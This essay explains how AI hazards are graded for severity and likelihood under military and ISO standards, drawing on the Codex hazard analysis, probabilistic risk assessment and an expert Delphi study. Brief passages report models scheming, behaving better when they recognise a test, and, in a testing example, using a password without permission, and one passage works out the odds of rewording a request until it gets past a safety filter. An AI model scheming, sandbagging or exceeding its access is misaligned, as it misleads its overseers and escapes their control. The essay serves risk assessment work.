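# Classifying AI hazards by the response they require and the risk that is acceptable

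## What a hazard is and why hazards are sorted by response

Hazard classification means listing the ways a system could do harm and sorting them so that the people responsible know what to do about each one. Engineers developed it for machinery, aircraft and weapons, and AI developers have adopted much of it because they face the same problem. A team about to release a language model can name dozens of things that might go wrong. Some should stop the release, some need to be fixed first, and some are tolerable as they are.

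Insecure code is a typical entry on a list of AI hazards. Suppose a programmer uses a code-writing model to improve an old codebase that contains a bug. The model continues the buggy code with more defects, the programmer accepts the suggestion, and the finished product lets an intruder read customers' data. Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) recorded a hazard of this kind in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, when they assessed Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model.

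The usual vocabulary for analysing such a case comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, in which two international standards bodies advise people who write safety standards. Two other documents are constantly cited with it. ISO 31000 is a general guideline for managing risk across all of an organisation's activities. MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), sets out the standard practice for American military programmes to find hazards, eliminate those they can and reduce the risk from the rest. The current text is an amended version, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023).

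### The terms, applied to insecure code

Guide 51 defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. Here, the hazard is the model's tendency to continue buggy code with more bugs, even if this has not yet harmed anyone. A hazardous event is an event that can cause harm. In this case, the programmer accepts a vulnerable suggestion and ships it. Harm is the injury or damage itself, here the loss of private data and the consequences for the people it belonged to.

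That last example fits the ISO/IEC guide's definition of harm poorly, because the definition covers only people's health, property and the environment. Khlaaf and colleagues found the standard definitions too narrow for language models and added discrimination, denial of important services, human rights infringements and the erosion of democratic structures. For AI, harm therefore has to mean injury or damage to people, property, rights, society or the environment.

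Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. The likelihood depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, how often the hazardous event occurs, and what chance people have to avoid or limit the harm. For insecure code, these factors are how many programmers give the model buggy code, how often a flawed suggestion ends up in a product, and how often a reviewer catches the flaw before an intruder finds it.

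A safeguard is a measure that lowers the likelihood or severity. For the Codex hazard, Khlaaf and colleagues listed static analysis (software that scans code for flaws without running it), training meant to block malicious suggestions, and documentation of the model's limits. The risk before safeguards is the inherent risk, and the risk that remains is the residual risk.

Guide 51 defines residual risk but not inherent risk. The closest term in MIL-STD-882E is "initial risk", the first assessment of an identified hazard, which then serves as a fixed baseline. Initial risk can differ from inherent risk. ISO/IEC remark that designers usually build in some safety by instinct, so the first assessment of a product may already reflect safeguards that nobody wrote down.

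Khlaaf and colleagues rated the insecure-code hazard 2B before safeguards and 2C after. The number is a severity grade, and 2 means "critical". The letter is a likelihood grade, and it drops from "probable" to "occasional". Severity stays the same, as one would expect, because a code scanner makes data theft rarer but no less bad when it happens. The change in likelihood is enough to change the required response. At 2B, operations stop until someone has fixed the problem, while at 2C, upper management decides whether to accept the risk. The 2C rating is more a forecast than a measurement, because Khlaaf and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how far each safeguard lowers a rating.

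### Three things that people call a hazard

Most safety engineers would expect "hazard" to mean a potential source of harm. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) applies this meaning to robots controlled by a language model: a hot surface is a hazard, a person within its reach makes the situation hazardous, and the injury is the harm. A list of hazards in this sense has one entry for each way the system can hurt someone, and a team can ask how bad and how likely each harm would be.

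In *AI Hazard Management*, a method from Siemens for industrial AI, Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2023) use "AI hazards" to mean the underlying causes of a system's failure to maintain its intended function. They list 24, including biased training data, wrong labels, missing documentation and data drift (a gradual change in the data a system receives after release). They focus on causes because a system that learns its behaviour from large amounts of data is hard to evaluate directly in operation, whereas people can inspect the causes while they are still building it.

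When a hazard list records root causes, its entries no longer match harms one to one. Schnitzer and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that detects light-skinned pedestrians more reliably than dark-skinned ones. A list of sources of harm would have one entry for this, while a list of root causes might have several: the training data, the loss function (the measure of error that training minimises), and the metrics the developers used to judge the model. Some root causes also have no severity of their own. Missing documentation, for example, does harm only through the mistakes it lets through. But listing root causes gives developers more time to act, because they can correct a biased dataset before there is any system to release.

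A more serious problem with defining a hazard as a cause of failure is that the list then has no obvious place for a system that does harm by working well. The Codex analysis includes such a case, in which someone describes an aerospace or weapons system and the model successfully writes part of it. Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) makes the general point that safety engineering looks for the harm a system may do while meeting its specification. The Siemens definition could cover such harm if the intended function included more than accuracy, which Schnitzer and colleagues allow, giving the example of fairness in a tool that screens job applicants. But somebody would first have to think of "doesn't help to build weapons" and write it into the specification, when the hazard list was supposed to identify such problems.

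Security specialists start from threats, which Khlaaf defines as undesirable events that can affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. In practice, a threat can lead to a hazard or count as one. Security work protects the system from outside interference, whereas safety work prevents the system from harming the world around it. Once threats count as hazards, the list includes deliberate attacks, such as someone planting vulnerable code where a developer will collect it as training data. Likelihood then depends partly on the adversary's goals and resources. For example, Schnitzer and colleagues judge an attack with manipulated data on an AI fault detector for power grids to be extremely unlikely because it would take so much effort. That judgement can become outdated even if the detector stays the same, because adversaries' goals and resources can change.

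Some schemes don't cover deliberate attacks well. MIL-STD-882E defines a mishap as unintentional, so an attack fits it badly, whereas Guide 51 at least covers misuse that a supplier could reasonably foresee. Khlaaf would include threats in a wider safety assessment rather than replace that assessment with a threat model, because methods for scoring vulnerabilities weren't designed to measure the harm a system does to others.

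The Guide 51 sense of "hazard" works best for deciding about a release, because severity and likelihood are properties of harms. The list can still include root causes. The Department of Defense calls them "causal factors", meaning mechanisms that trigger a hazard, and most of the 24 Siemens entries would fit in a column with that heading.

### Where the sorting happens

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, set out the stages that risk-management standards have in common. In order, a team has to:

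1. set criteria, which means fixing what the system is for, who will use it and how much risk is acceptable;
2. identify the hazards, the events that could follow from them and the safeguards already in place;
3. analyse each risk, by estimating severity and likelihood;
4. evaluate it, by comparing the estimate with the criteria;
5. reduce the risks that fail the comparison, and assess them again.

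A team classifies hazards by response during evaluation, when a rating such as 2B becomes an instruction to stop. The criteria define the classes, so a team that writes its criteria after seeing the ratings can set them to keep its launch on schedule.

A rougher sorting happens earlier, when people decide what goes on the list. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, find this unsettled for the most capable general-purpose models. Their example is goal misspecification, where developers give a system a goal that differs from what they want. Some researchers analyze only catastrophes, with billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. It is unclear whether a misspecified goal becomes a hazardous event only when it could do damage on that scale, and who decides. Under Guide 51 it would be a hazard at any scale, and the size of the possible harm would be considered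 during the analysis. This seems better, because a threshold applied during identification removes entries before anyone has analyzed them.

Assessors also need to test an AI system's abilities before they list its hazards. An engineer who assesses a pump knows roughly what it can do, but Khlaaf and colleagues couldn't assume this of Codex, so they tested it first and used the results to estimate likelihoods. Codex struggled to reason about four or more interdependent variables and could not turn a high-level specification into a whole system. They therefore gave the weapons hazard the lowest likelihood grade, "improbable", though they gave it the worst severity grade. Such an estimate holds only for the model tested, and they noted that the risk might grow as the model advanced.

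Reducing a risk seldom eliminates it. ISO/IEC put design changes first, then guards, then information for users, because guards can fail and people may not follow instructions. Feakins and colleagues cite a training technique that OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI evaluation group, reported had cut a model's "scheming" from over 10% to under 1%. Someone still has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. The Department of Defense makes that decision a separate element of its process, in which a designated authority must accept the risk before the system exposes anyone to it.

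The standards define risk differently, which affects what goes on a list of hazards. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on objectives, so a missed sales target could qualify. Ziosi and colleagues take the order of steps from ISO 31000 but prefer Guide 51 for the content because it is about harm.

### Sorting by topic and sorting by response

Many AI hazard lists sort hazards by topic, such as bias, cyberattacks or privacy, and don't include a response to each hazard. *AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons that tests the answers of generative AI systems, groups hazards as physical, nonphysical or contextual. A topic list helps people remember hazards, notice subjects nobody has looked at, and route each entry to someone who understands it, but that person can't tell from the list whether to delay the release. Khlaaf similarly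 complains that catalogues of possible AI harms leave out how the harms apply to a particular system and how likely they are there.

A response class, by contrast, is a category of hazards defined by what someone must do about them. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act followed this principle. It prohibited systems with unacceptable risks, imposed requirements on high-risk systems and left the others largely alone (Schuett, 2022, *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*). Sorting by topic and sorting by response can also be mixed. The contextual group in *AILuminate* contains sexual content and specialised advice, which have little in common as topics. They are grouped together because they do harm only in some settings, so a tester may switch them off.

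A hazard's topic does little to determine the response it requires, as the example of bias shows. Schnitzer and colleagues examined a neural network that looks for a kind of ground fault in power lines that can start wildfires. Their list of hazards includes discriminatory bias in the data, so they had to consider it. Because the network was trained only on measurements of voltage and current, they ruled the hazard out as irrelevant, recorded the argument and took no further action.

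Khlaaf gives a sample entry for a skin-cancer classifier whose training data don't properly represent some groups. The classifier is more likely to miss a cancer or call it benign on non-white skin. The entry is rated 2B, which means stop and fix it immediately in the Codex framework on which Khlaaf builds. Both entries concern bias in training data, but they require different responses, so any single rule for "bias" would prescribe the wrong response to one of them.

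The power grid assessment may rule out bias too quickly. In their discussion of data drift, Schnitzer and colleagues observe that the detector might perform worse in some places than in others because temperature and humidity affect its input. If the places where it performed worse were poor, the system would treat groups of people unequally, even though its data contains no people. A team that had already ruled out bias could easily miss this.

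Hazards on different topics can also need the same response. In the Codex analysis, insecure code comes under alignment, the heading for behaviour that departs from what the user intended. Code that encodes bias, for instance by assuming that there are only two genders, comes under applications. Khlaaf and colleagues rated both hazards 2B before safeguards and 2C after, so both go to the same senior manager.

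## Severity: grading how bad the harm would be

The 2 in a rating such as 2B comes from a severity scale, a short list of grades ordered by how bad the harm would be. Each grade needs a description clear enough for two people to give the same event the same grade. "Serious injury" is a weak description because people disagree about what is serious. "Three people in hospital" is better because anyone can count them. The severity grade assumes that the harm happens, and the likelihood rating covers how often.

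Khlaaf and colleagues adapted their scale from MIL-STD-882E, a Department of Defense standard under which hazards are graded by death or injury, environmental damage, and financial loss. A hazard gets the highest grade it reaches on any of these, and lesser harms of different kinds don't combine into a higher grade. Suppose a fire could put two workers in hospital for a week, do moderate damage to a river and cost $900,000. That hazard is "marginal", the third most severe of four grades, because it falls just short of "critical" on all three measures. It would be "critical" if the fire could put a third worker in hospital.

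Some requirements depend on a hazard's severity, however unlikely the harm is. The Department of Defense calls anything in the top two grades "safety-critical" and tells programmes not to rely solely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment against such hazards. A language model's usage policy is its closest equivalent to a warning sign, so by the same rule a developer shouldn't rely on the policy alone to control a critical hazard.

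### Which outcome to grade

Most hazards can end in more than one way, so the assessor has to choose which outcome to grade. The most likely result of the insecure-code hazard might be a small data leak that costs a company $300,000 to clean up, which is marginal on the military scale. But Khlaaf and colleagues also warn that vulnerable code could end up in safety-critical systems. If it ran in a hospital's infusion pumps, it could kill a patient, which would make the hazard catastrophic. They grade the hazard critical, which is between marginal and catastrophic.

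The military grades describe what "could result" from a hazard, which favours the worst outcome. Taken literally, this wording makes the scale nearly useless, because someone with enough imagination can connect almost any software to a death. Most hazards usually end in something trivial, so a team that grades the most likely outcome will overlook the rare disaster. A common compromise is to grade the worst credible outcome, meaning the worst that informed people think could happen given how customers use the system. Two teams can still disagree about what is credible, especially when the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know what its customers will build.

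The team has to use the likelihood of whichever outcome it picks. If it combines the severity of the patient's death with the likelihood of the ordinary data leak, the result doesn't describe a real risk.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, largely avoid choosing a single outcome to grade. Their framework, which borrows from nuclear and aerospace engineering, lets assessors give one scenario several pairs of severity and likelihood. Insecure code could have one pair for the leak and another for the harm to the patient. The summary shows the highest risk level among the scenarios, because an average could hide a rare disaster. This seems better than arguing over a single outcome, although it gives the team more to estimate.

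### OpenAI's grades beside the military ones

| Grade | Department of Defense | Khlaaf and colleagues, for language model interfaces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Catastrophic: a death, permanent total disability, significant environmental damage that nobody can reverse, or a loss of $10 million or more | Catastrophic: a death, permanent total disability, "direct harm", loss of the system, or significant environmental damage that nobody can reverse |
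| 2 | Critical: permanent partial disability, at least three people in hospital, significant but reversible environmental damage, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million | Critical: permanent partial disability; injuries, incitement, manipulation, radicalisation or discrimination that may put several people in hospital; consequential error affecting many people; or significant but reversible environmental damage |
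| 3 | Marginal: an injury or illness that costs at least one working day, moderate reversible environmental damage, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million | Major: injury or consequential error affecting a few people, or moderate reversible environmental damage |
| 4 | Negligible: an injury or illness that costs no working days, minimal environmental damage, or a loss under $100,000 | Minor: injury or consequential error without long-term harm, or minimal environmental damage |

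Khlaaf and colleagues found the standard grades too narrow. They kept the bodily injuries and environmental damage, dropped the dollar amounts, and added harms that text can cause. A language model's output mostly does harm through people who read it or act on it. Under the military grades, talking someone into extremism or wrongly refusing them a loan would count only if somebody was hospitalized or lost a lot of money.

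They therefore defined four kinds of loss to support the grades. The broadest, direct harm, covers physical, emotional and psychological injury, damage to property or the environment, and the harms they had added to the standard definition, such as the denial of consequential services. The model's output only has to contribute to the risk of such harm. Examples include abusive text that makes a reader suffer and a model that helps control a machine that damages its surroundings.

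In incitement, manipulation or radicalisation, an AI system's output causes harm by influencing a person's decisions. The output has to be a significant cause of the person hurting themselves or others, damaging property or the environment, or joining an extremist group. Khlaaf and colleagues give the example of a recommendation engine that steers users towards hateful content.

Discriminatory harm means the output helps perpetuate systemic harm against a group. For example, a model might mark down loan applicants from certain neighbourhoods in a way the human managers don't understand, or produce racist text.

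The last kind of loss is consequential error, where the output leads people or institutions into a misjudgement that makes someone's life worse. An example is a tool that claims to detect criminality from a person's face. Misinformation counts only if it leads to harm, so this category excludes a wrong answer about whom a celebrity is dating.

These definitions fill a gap, but they fit the grades badly. All direct harm is in the top grade, so a paragraph of abuse that upsets one reader is formally as severe as a death, while a physical injury to a few people is two grades lower. Similar cases can also end up in different grades. A therapy chatbot that encourages a user's suicide is an example of direct harm, but one that encourages a user's violence is an example of incitement, which is in the second grade. Khlaaf and colleagues presumably didn't intend this, but assessors shouldn't have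 to guess what a written definition means.

In 2023, Khlaaf removed the hospital test from the critical grade, so discrimination now qualifies if it may cause mental or physical harm. Direct harm stayed at the top. The revision also brought back material losses, in steps from "negligible" to "significant", but without amounts. The military dollar figures are crude, but an assessor can check an estimate against them.

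The Department of Defense also lets programmes write their own definitions if they derive them from the standard ones and get formal approval. A company that writes severity grades for its own model usually has no higher authority to approve them.

### One death and a million deaths

On both scales, a hazard that could kill one person gets the same grade as one that could kill a million. This matters less for a vehicle or a missile, because the size of the machine limits the damage. Wisakanto and colleagues make this point about rockets, which can fail catastrophically but only within limits that engineers understand well. They think advanced AI could do harm without such limits. If they are right, a developer with several grade 1 hazards can't tell from the grades which deserves attention first.

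Their own scale has six bands, each with a minimum number of deaths and rough equivalents in other kinds of harm.

| Band | Deaths, at least | Damage, at least | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2. Tragic | 20 | $200 million | A plane crash |
| 3. Severe | 700 | $7 billion | Hurricane Katrina |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion (probably a misprint for $400 billion) | The Iraq War |
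| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | The Second World War |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | A third world war |

The lowest band starts at one death or $10 million, which is also where the top military grade, "catastrophic", starts. Wisakanto and colleagues have in effect divided that grade into six. An event that the Department of Defense grades as catastrophic can be "marginal but non-trivial" in their bands, so a grade's name means little outside its own scale. The two scales serve different decisions. Most hazards from a shop's customer-service chatbot would be too small for the six bands, while the military scale would be too coarse for assessing whether a model could help to start a pandemic.

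The boundaries come from the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Wisakanto and colleagues start at 21 and keep multiplying by the next number in the sequence. This gives 21, 714 (21 × 34), 39,270 (714 × 55), about 3.5 million and about 503 million, which they round. Each band is therefore wider than the last. The top of the first is about 20 times its bottom, and the top of the fifth is more than 140 times. They chose widening bands to reflect how harm from AI could cascade from local incidents to whole societies.

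The fifth band gives the same grade to a hazard that kills four million people and one that kills 400 million. Narrower bands would distinguish the two, but only if somebody could estimate the death toll that closely, and nobody can for events without precedent. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore defend coarse bands as protection against false precision.

The top band is still open-ended, so it contains both the deaths of 500 million people and the extinction of humanity. Anyone who thinks extinction is far worse, because it also rules out all later generations, would want a seventh band.

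### Small harms to very many people

Suppose a chatbot recommends a home remedy that gives a million people a headache for one evening, and none of them misses work. By the military's injury criterion, this harm is negligible however many people it affects. But the Department of Defense also counts the costs of personal injury and illness as monetary loss. If each headache costs $10 in painkillers, the total is $10 million, which is catastrophic by the monetary criterion. The event gets the higher of the two grades.

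Some people will find this absurd because they think no number of headaches is as bad as a death. Others will say that a million headaches is a great deal of pain and that a severity scale should count it. The dollar criterion does add small harms together, though probably not by design, since it was meant to cover damaged equipment as well as injured people.

Khlaaf and colleagues class a consequential error as major if it affects "a few" individuals and critical if it affects "many", but they don't put a number on either. An error that affects many people without lasting harm fits both the critical and the minor descriptions. Such errors are not rare for a product with millions of users.

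The severity grade also depends on what the team counts as one event. If it grades single conversations, every entry on the list may be minor, and the list will leave out the total harm. Wisakanto and colleagues use the word "accrual" for small harms that add up to a large one, which becomes more likely as more people use the system. They describe a diagnostic system with a slight bias. Its errors accumulate, other healthcare providers adopt similar models with the same bias, and doctors come to rely on them, until some group of patients gets systematically worse care. A team can identify this kind of harm only if it grades the harm from all use of the system over a set period, such as a year, and estimates the likelihood over the same period.

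### Harms to rights and to one group

The patients in that example would have a complaint even if there were few errors in total, because the errors fall on them and not on everyone else. Where a harm could be concentrated on one demographic group, Khlaaf and colleagues considered its distribution as well as its severity and likelihood. They called distribution a critical consideration for the biased-code hazard.

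However, the rating doesn't record how the harm is distributed, so a reader can't tell whether distribution raised the grade or by how much. A separate field for who bears the harm would solve this, and that record would still be available when the system changed and someone had to rate the hazard again.

The grades are also hard to apply to discrimination, because an assessor could use the text to defend either "critical" or "catastrophic" for the same harm. A model that wrongly refuses loans to one group is unlikely to put anyone in hospital, so it seems to fail the test for critical discriminatory harm. It could still be critical as a consequential error that affects many people. But it also denies people a consequential service, which counts as direct harm and is therefore catastrophic.

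Some scholars doubt that such harms belong on a severity scale. One reason is that harm comes in degrees, whereas lawyers traditionally ask a yes-or-no question about whether someone has violated a right. Malgieri and Santos (2025) explain this difference in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*. Another reason is that rights violations are hard to quantify. Grozdanovski and De Cooman, in *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights*, contrast the violations that the EU's proposed AI Act was meant to prevent with threats of physical harm, which can be measured. Ziosi and colleagues think discrimination is hard to estimate clearly even when assessors use words instead of numbers. They also warn that scores can mislead people who use them to compare risks in different domains.

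Malgieri and Santos also focus on rights, but they place interferences with rights on a spectrum from ordinary social contact to outright violation. Developers have to judge in advance how bad an interference could be, whereas a court decides afterwards whether a violation occurred. European law already requires such advance assessments, which Malgieri and Santos consider meaningless without criteria for measuring severity. They propose several parameters, some objective and some subjective, to measure severity for individuals, groups and society. They find words like "gravity" and "magnitude", which many existing methods use, too vague or circular to help. The same objection applies to OpenAI's "consequential" error.

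Interferences with rights do vary in severity. Reading one private email and publishing someone's medical records both violate privacy, and the second is plainly worse. But this only ranks harms within one right, and doesn't show how a leaked medical record compares with a broken arm.

One way to avoid that comparison is to keep the scores separate. The FRIAct method, described in *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights*, scores severity and probability separately for each right in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Wisakanto and colleagues think that a single figure for a whole system loses critical information, so they also report results under six headings, such as public health and governance. Separate scores give more detail, but a team with only one engineer available still has to decide whether to work on the privacy problem or the safety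 problem.

Two harms can share a grade without being equally bad. The top military grade includes both a death and a $10 million loss, and people can agree that both need a senior person's attention without believing that a life is worth $10 million. A shared grade can simply mean that the harms require the same level of response, so a severe violation of rights can have the same grade as a severe injury.

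This defence doesn't extend to scales that equate amounts of different harms. Wisakanto and colleagues based their bands on numbers of deaths and then translated them into other kinds of harm. Their lowest band equates one death with 300 people out of work for a year or more. An assessor can use that band to decide who should look at a hazard without accepting that the two harms are equally bad, but anyone who uses it to trade deaths against jobs has to accept that they are.

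## Likelihood, and what replaces it when it cannot be estimated

The B in a rating such as 2B is a likelihood grade, usually one of the five in the Department of Defense standard MIL-STD-882E. The standard describes each grade in words, both for a single item, such as one aircraft, and for a whole fleet. An optional appendix adds probabilities.

| Grade | One item | Whole fleet | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
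| A. Frequent | Likely to happen often in its life | Happens continuously | 1 in 10 or more |
| B. Probable | Will happen several times in its life | Will happen frequently | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| C. Occasional | Likely to happen at some point in its life | Will happen several times | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| D. Remote | Unlikely, but possible | Unlikely, but reasonable to expect | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 |
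| E. Improbable | So unlikely that one can assume it won't happen | Unlikely, but possible | Less than 1 in a million |

A sixth grade, "eliminated", covers hazards that no longer exist. Warnings and training can never earn it, however well they work.

The "probable" and "occasional" likelihood bands each cover a factor of ten, while "remote" covers a factor of a thousand. A safeguard can therefore make a harm 500 times less likely, from 1 in 1,500 to 1 in 750,000, and still leave its grade at D.

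The same word can also mean different numbers in different schemes. Khlaaf defines "occasional" as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, a range that includes all of the military's "probable" band. A likelihood of 5% is therefore "probable" on the military scale but "occasional" on Khlaaf's. Under the Codex framework, a critical hazard means stopping operations if it is rated "probable" and asking upper management if it is rated "occasional".

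### A likelihood needs a unit

The probabilities in the military table must refer to something shorter than an item's life, such as one flight or one year. Otherwise the table's words and numbers would contradict each other, because a "probable" harm will happen several times in an item's life, yet its probability is below 1 in 10. The Department of Defense lets each programme choose the unit, and its suggestions include flight hours, missile firings, miles driven and years of service. It requires programmes to document the numerical definitions they use.

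For a product with many users, the likelihood rating depends heavily on whether it is measured per query, per day or per person over a year. Suppose a chatbot answers 50 million queries a day, and one answer in ten million leads to a serious injury. Per query, the harm is "improbable". At that rate, however, the chatbot causes five injuries a day on average, or about 1,800 a year. If the injuries are independent, the chance of at least one on a given day is 1 − e⁻⁵, or 99.3%, which makes the harm "frequent". A person who asks ten questions a day runs a risk of about 1 in 2,700 over a year, which is "remote".

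All three grades are correct, but they suit different decisions. Someone deciding whether to use the chatbot needs the risk per user. A developer deciding whether to release it needs the risk from all use over the period it chose for grading severity, such as a year, because grading per query can make almost any hazard look improbable.

Testing can't establish very low failure rates either. A system that fails at a rate *p* passes *n* independent tests in a row with probability of about e^(−*pn*), which drops to 5% when *pn* is about 3. So *n* tests without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below 3/*n*. To show that the chatbot injures someone in fewer than one query in ten million, its developer would need 30 million harmless answers to questions that resemble the ones real users ask. For the harm to be improbable across all use in a year, the rate would have to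 be below about one in 18 quadrillion.

### Why AI hazards resist likelihood grades

Engineers can usually estimate how often hardware will fail because parts fail at random. Wear breaks one valve this week and another next year, but engineers who observe thousands of valves can calculate the average time between failures. Khlaaf argues that software doesn't fail like this. In a race condition, for example, two parts of a program wrongly use the same data at the same moment. The cause lies in the design, and only a design change will remove it. Safety engineers call such failures systematic. Every copy of the program has the same flaw, so observing more copies teaches an engineer much less than observing more valves.

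Khlaaf concludes that measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible and draws attention away from the design flaws that make software unsafe. The Department of Defense similarly calls the failure probability of a single function in ordinary software "difficult at best" to determine and rules out using historical data to estimate it.

Neural networks make the problem worse. An engineer can assess a power grid by combining the failure rates of its generators, lines and transformers. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that nobody can divide a modern AI system into parts like these. The system may also fail in ways its designers never considered, for instance by meeting its objective in a way they didn't intend. Wisakanto and colleagues compare modelling such a system to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

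However, systematic failures can still have a frequency. A program that always crashes on 29 February will crash about once every four years. When a failure is hard to predict, the uncertainty comes from the inputs rather than from the program. A developer could likewise sample a chatbot's conversations and count the harmful answers. The argument from systematic failure rules out adding up the failure rates of parts, but not counting failures in real use. Counting works for common harms as long as people keep using the system in roughly the same way. Earlier counts stop being a reliable guide when the developer adds a feature, replaces the model or attracts a new kind of customer.

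Deliberate misuse makes failure counts unreliable much faster, because the people choosing the inputs want the system to fail. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of requests for dangerous instructions. A determined user who tries 200 different wordings, each with an independent 1% chance of getting through, has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. If that user posts the successful wording online, the next person succeeds at the first attempt. When the developer blocks that wording, the success rate falls again. The original 1% was a fair measurement of the filter, but it is a poor predictor of how often misusers will succeed.

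Test results may also not hold once an AI system is in use. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that some capabilities may appear only in real use, and that a system can change its behaviour by reasoning about its situation. A model that recognises that it is being tested could therefore behave better than it otherwise would.

Suppose testers leave a password within a model's reach in 1,000 trial tasks, and the model uses it without permission in 30 of them. A rate of 3% would be "probable" under the military bands. But every trial task gave the model an opportunity to misuse a password, and ordinary work may offer such opportunities much less often, in which case 3% would be too high an estimate for ordinary use. If the model held back because it suspected a test, 3% could be too low.

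Comparing two versions of the model doesn't remove the problem. If the previous version had used the password in 400 of the tasks, the fall to 30 could mean that the new version behaves better, recognizes tests better, or both.

### Estimating likelihood in bands

Somebody still has to decide about the release, and some risk analysts think a rough estimate of likelihood is better than none. Wisakanto and colleagues adapt probabilistic risk assessment for AI. The method became prominent in the Apollo programme and then spread to nuclear power, where engineers use it to trace the sequences of events that could damage a reactor's core and estimate how probable each one is. This shows them where in a sequence a safeguard would help most.

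For AI, Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to estimate probabilities in bands, such as orders of magnitude, rather than as exact figures. Assessors break a scenario into steps, combine theory with test results, and write down the assumptions behind each estimate. If the scenario is unauthorised access to sensitive information, they use theory to identify how an AI system might get in and tests to find out which of those routes work. A workbook then compiles the estimates into a report card for decision-makers.

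The insecure-code hazard might be estimated this way. Suppose that between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 suggestions contain a serious flaw, that reviewers miss between 1 in 10 and all of these, and that an intruder exploits between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 of the flaws they miss. Multiplying the low ends gives 1 in a million per suggestion, and multiplying the high ends gives 1 in 1,000, a range that covers the military's whole "remote" band. The result is uncertain by a factor of a thousand because each of the three steps is uncertain by a factor of ten.

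Multiplying the extremes exaggerates the uncertainty if the steps are independent, because all three estimates are unlikely to be at their worst together. But the steps may not be independent, since a programmer in a hurry may both write the buggy code that prompts the flawed suggestion and skip the review. The calculation is still useful because it shows that better review could cut the risk tenfold and gives critics three numbers to dispute.

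In *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, SaferAI argues that developers rely on likelihoods even when they refuse to state them. It describes a typical dispute about whether a model's safeguards are good enough. One person thinks a disaster with over a million deaths is quite likely despite the safeguards. The other puts the probability at about 5% and considers that acceptable, since doing nothing seems at least as risky. They disagree about how likely the disaster is and how much risk to accept, and the model's test scores alone can't settle either question.

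SaferAI's precedent is nuclear power. The early risk estimates were poor, but producing them forced experts to publish their methods, which outsiders then criticised and regulators helped to improve. The analogy is weaker for AI because, as Wisakanto and colleagues note, traditional assessments rely on historical failure data and on systems whose behaviour engineers understand well. SaferAI chose AI-enabled cyberattacks as its first case. This seems sensible, because cyberattacks are common enough that bad estimates can be corrected using data from real attacks, whereas an estimate of the chance that AI helps to cause a pandemic may never be corrected in this way.

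### Asking experts: the Delphi study

Where there is no failure data, numbers have to come from expert judgement. The largest such exercise for AI hazards is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study in which experts answered anonymously, saw one another's answers and reasons, and could then revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed every round.

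Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so each of the 24 risks received between 34 and 163 ratings. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, asked the experts to divide 100 points among five levels of severity according to how likely each level was over the next five years. "Substantial" harm meant, for example, up to 99 casualties, "severe" meant up to a million deaths, and "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in losses.

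They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. These are the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Mean severity, out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
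|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%, and none of the 24 fell below 5%. Three of the five are in the table, and the other two are environmental harm and the combined risk of inequality and unemployment.

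Spreading the points shows differences that an average would hide. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics have the same mean severity, but the experts thought dangerous capabilities were more likely to end in catastrophe. A team that recorded only the averages would treat the two alike, which is one of several errors that come from combining grades.

The intervals in the table show how precisely the study measured the panel's average, not the spread of individual experts' estimates, which was much wider. Saeri and colleagues report that typical estimates of expected harm clustered around "substantial", while opinions diverged sharply on the chance of catastrophe. Experts disagreed more about misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation, which have no track record, than about risks that have one, such as cybercrime. When all the experts chose their three greatest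 concerns from the full list, only 26.8% picked the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks.

Some of the disagreement was about what to count. One expert discussed a formula that overestimates kidney function in some groups of patients, so fewer of them get transplants. If the alternative is an expensive blood test that their insurance won't cover, it is unclear how many of the resulting deaths to blame on the formula. More data about deaths wouldn't settle this, because the experts first need to agree on a baseline.

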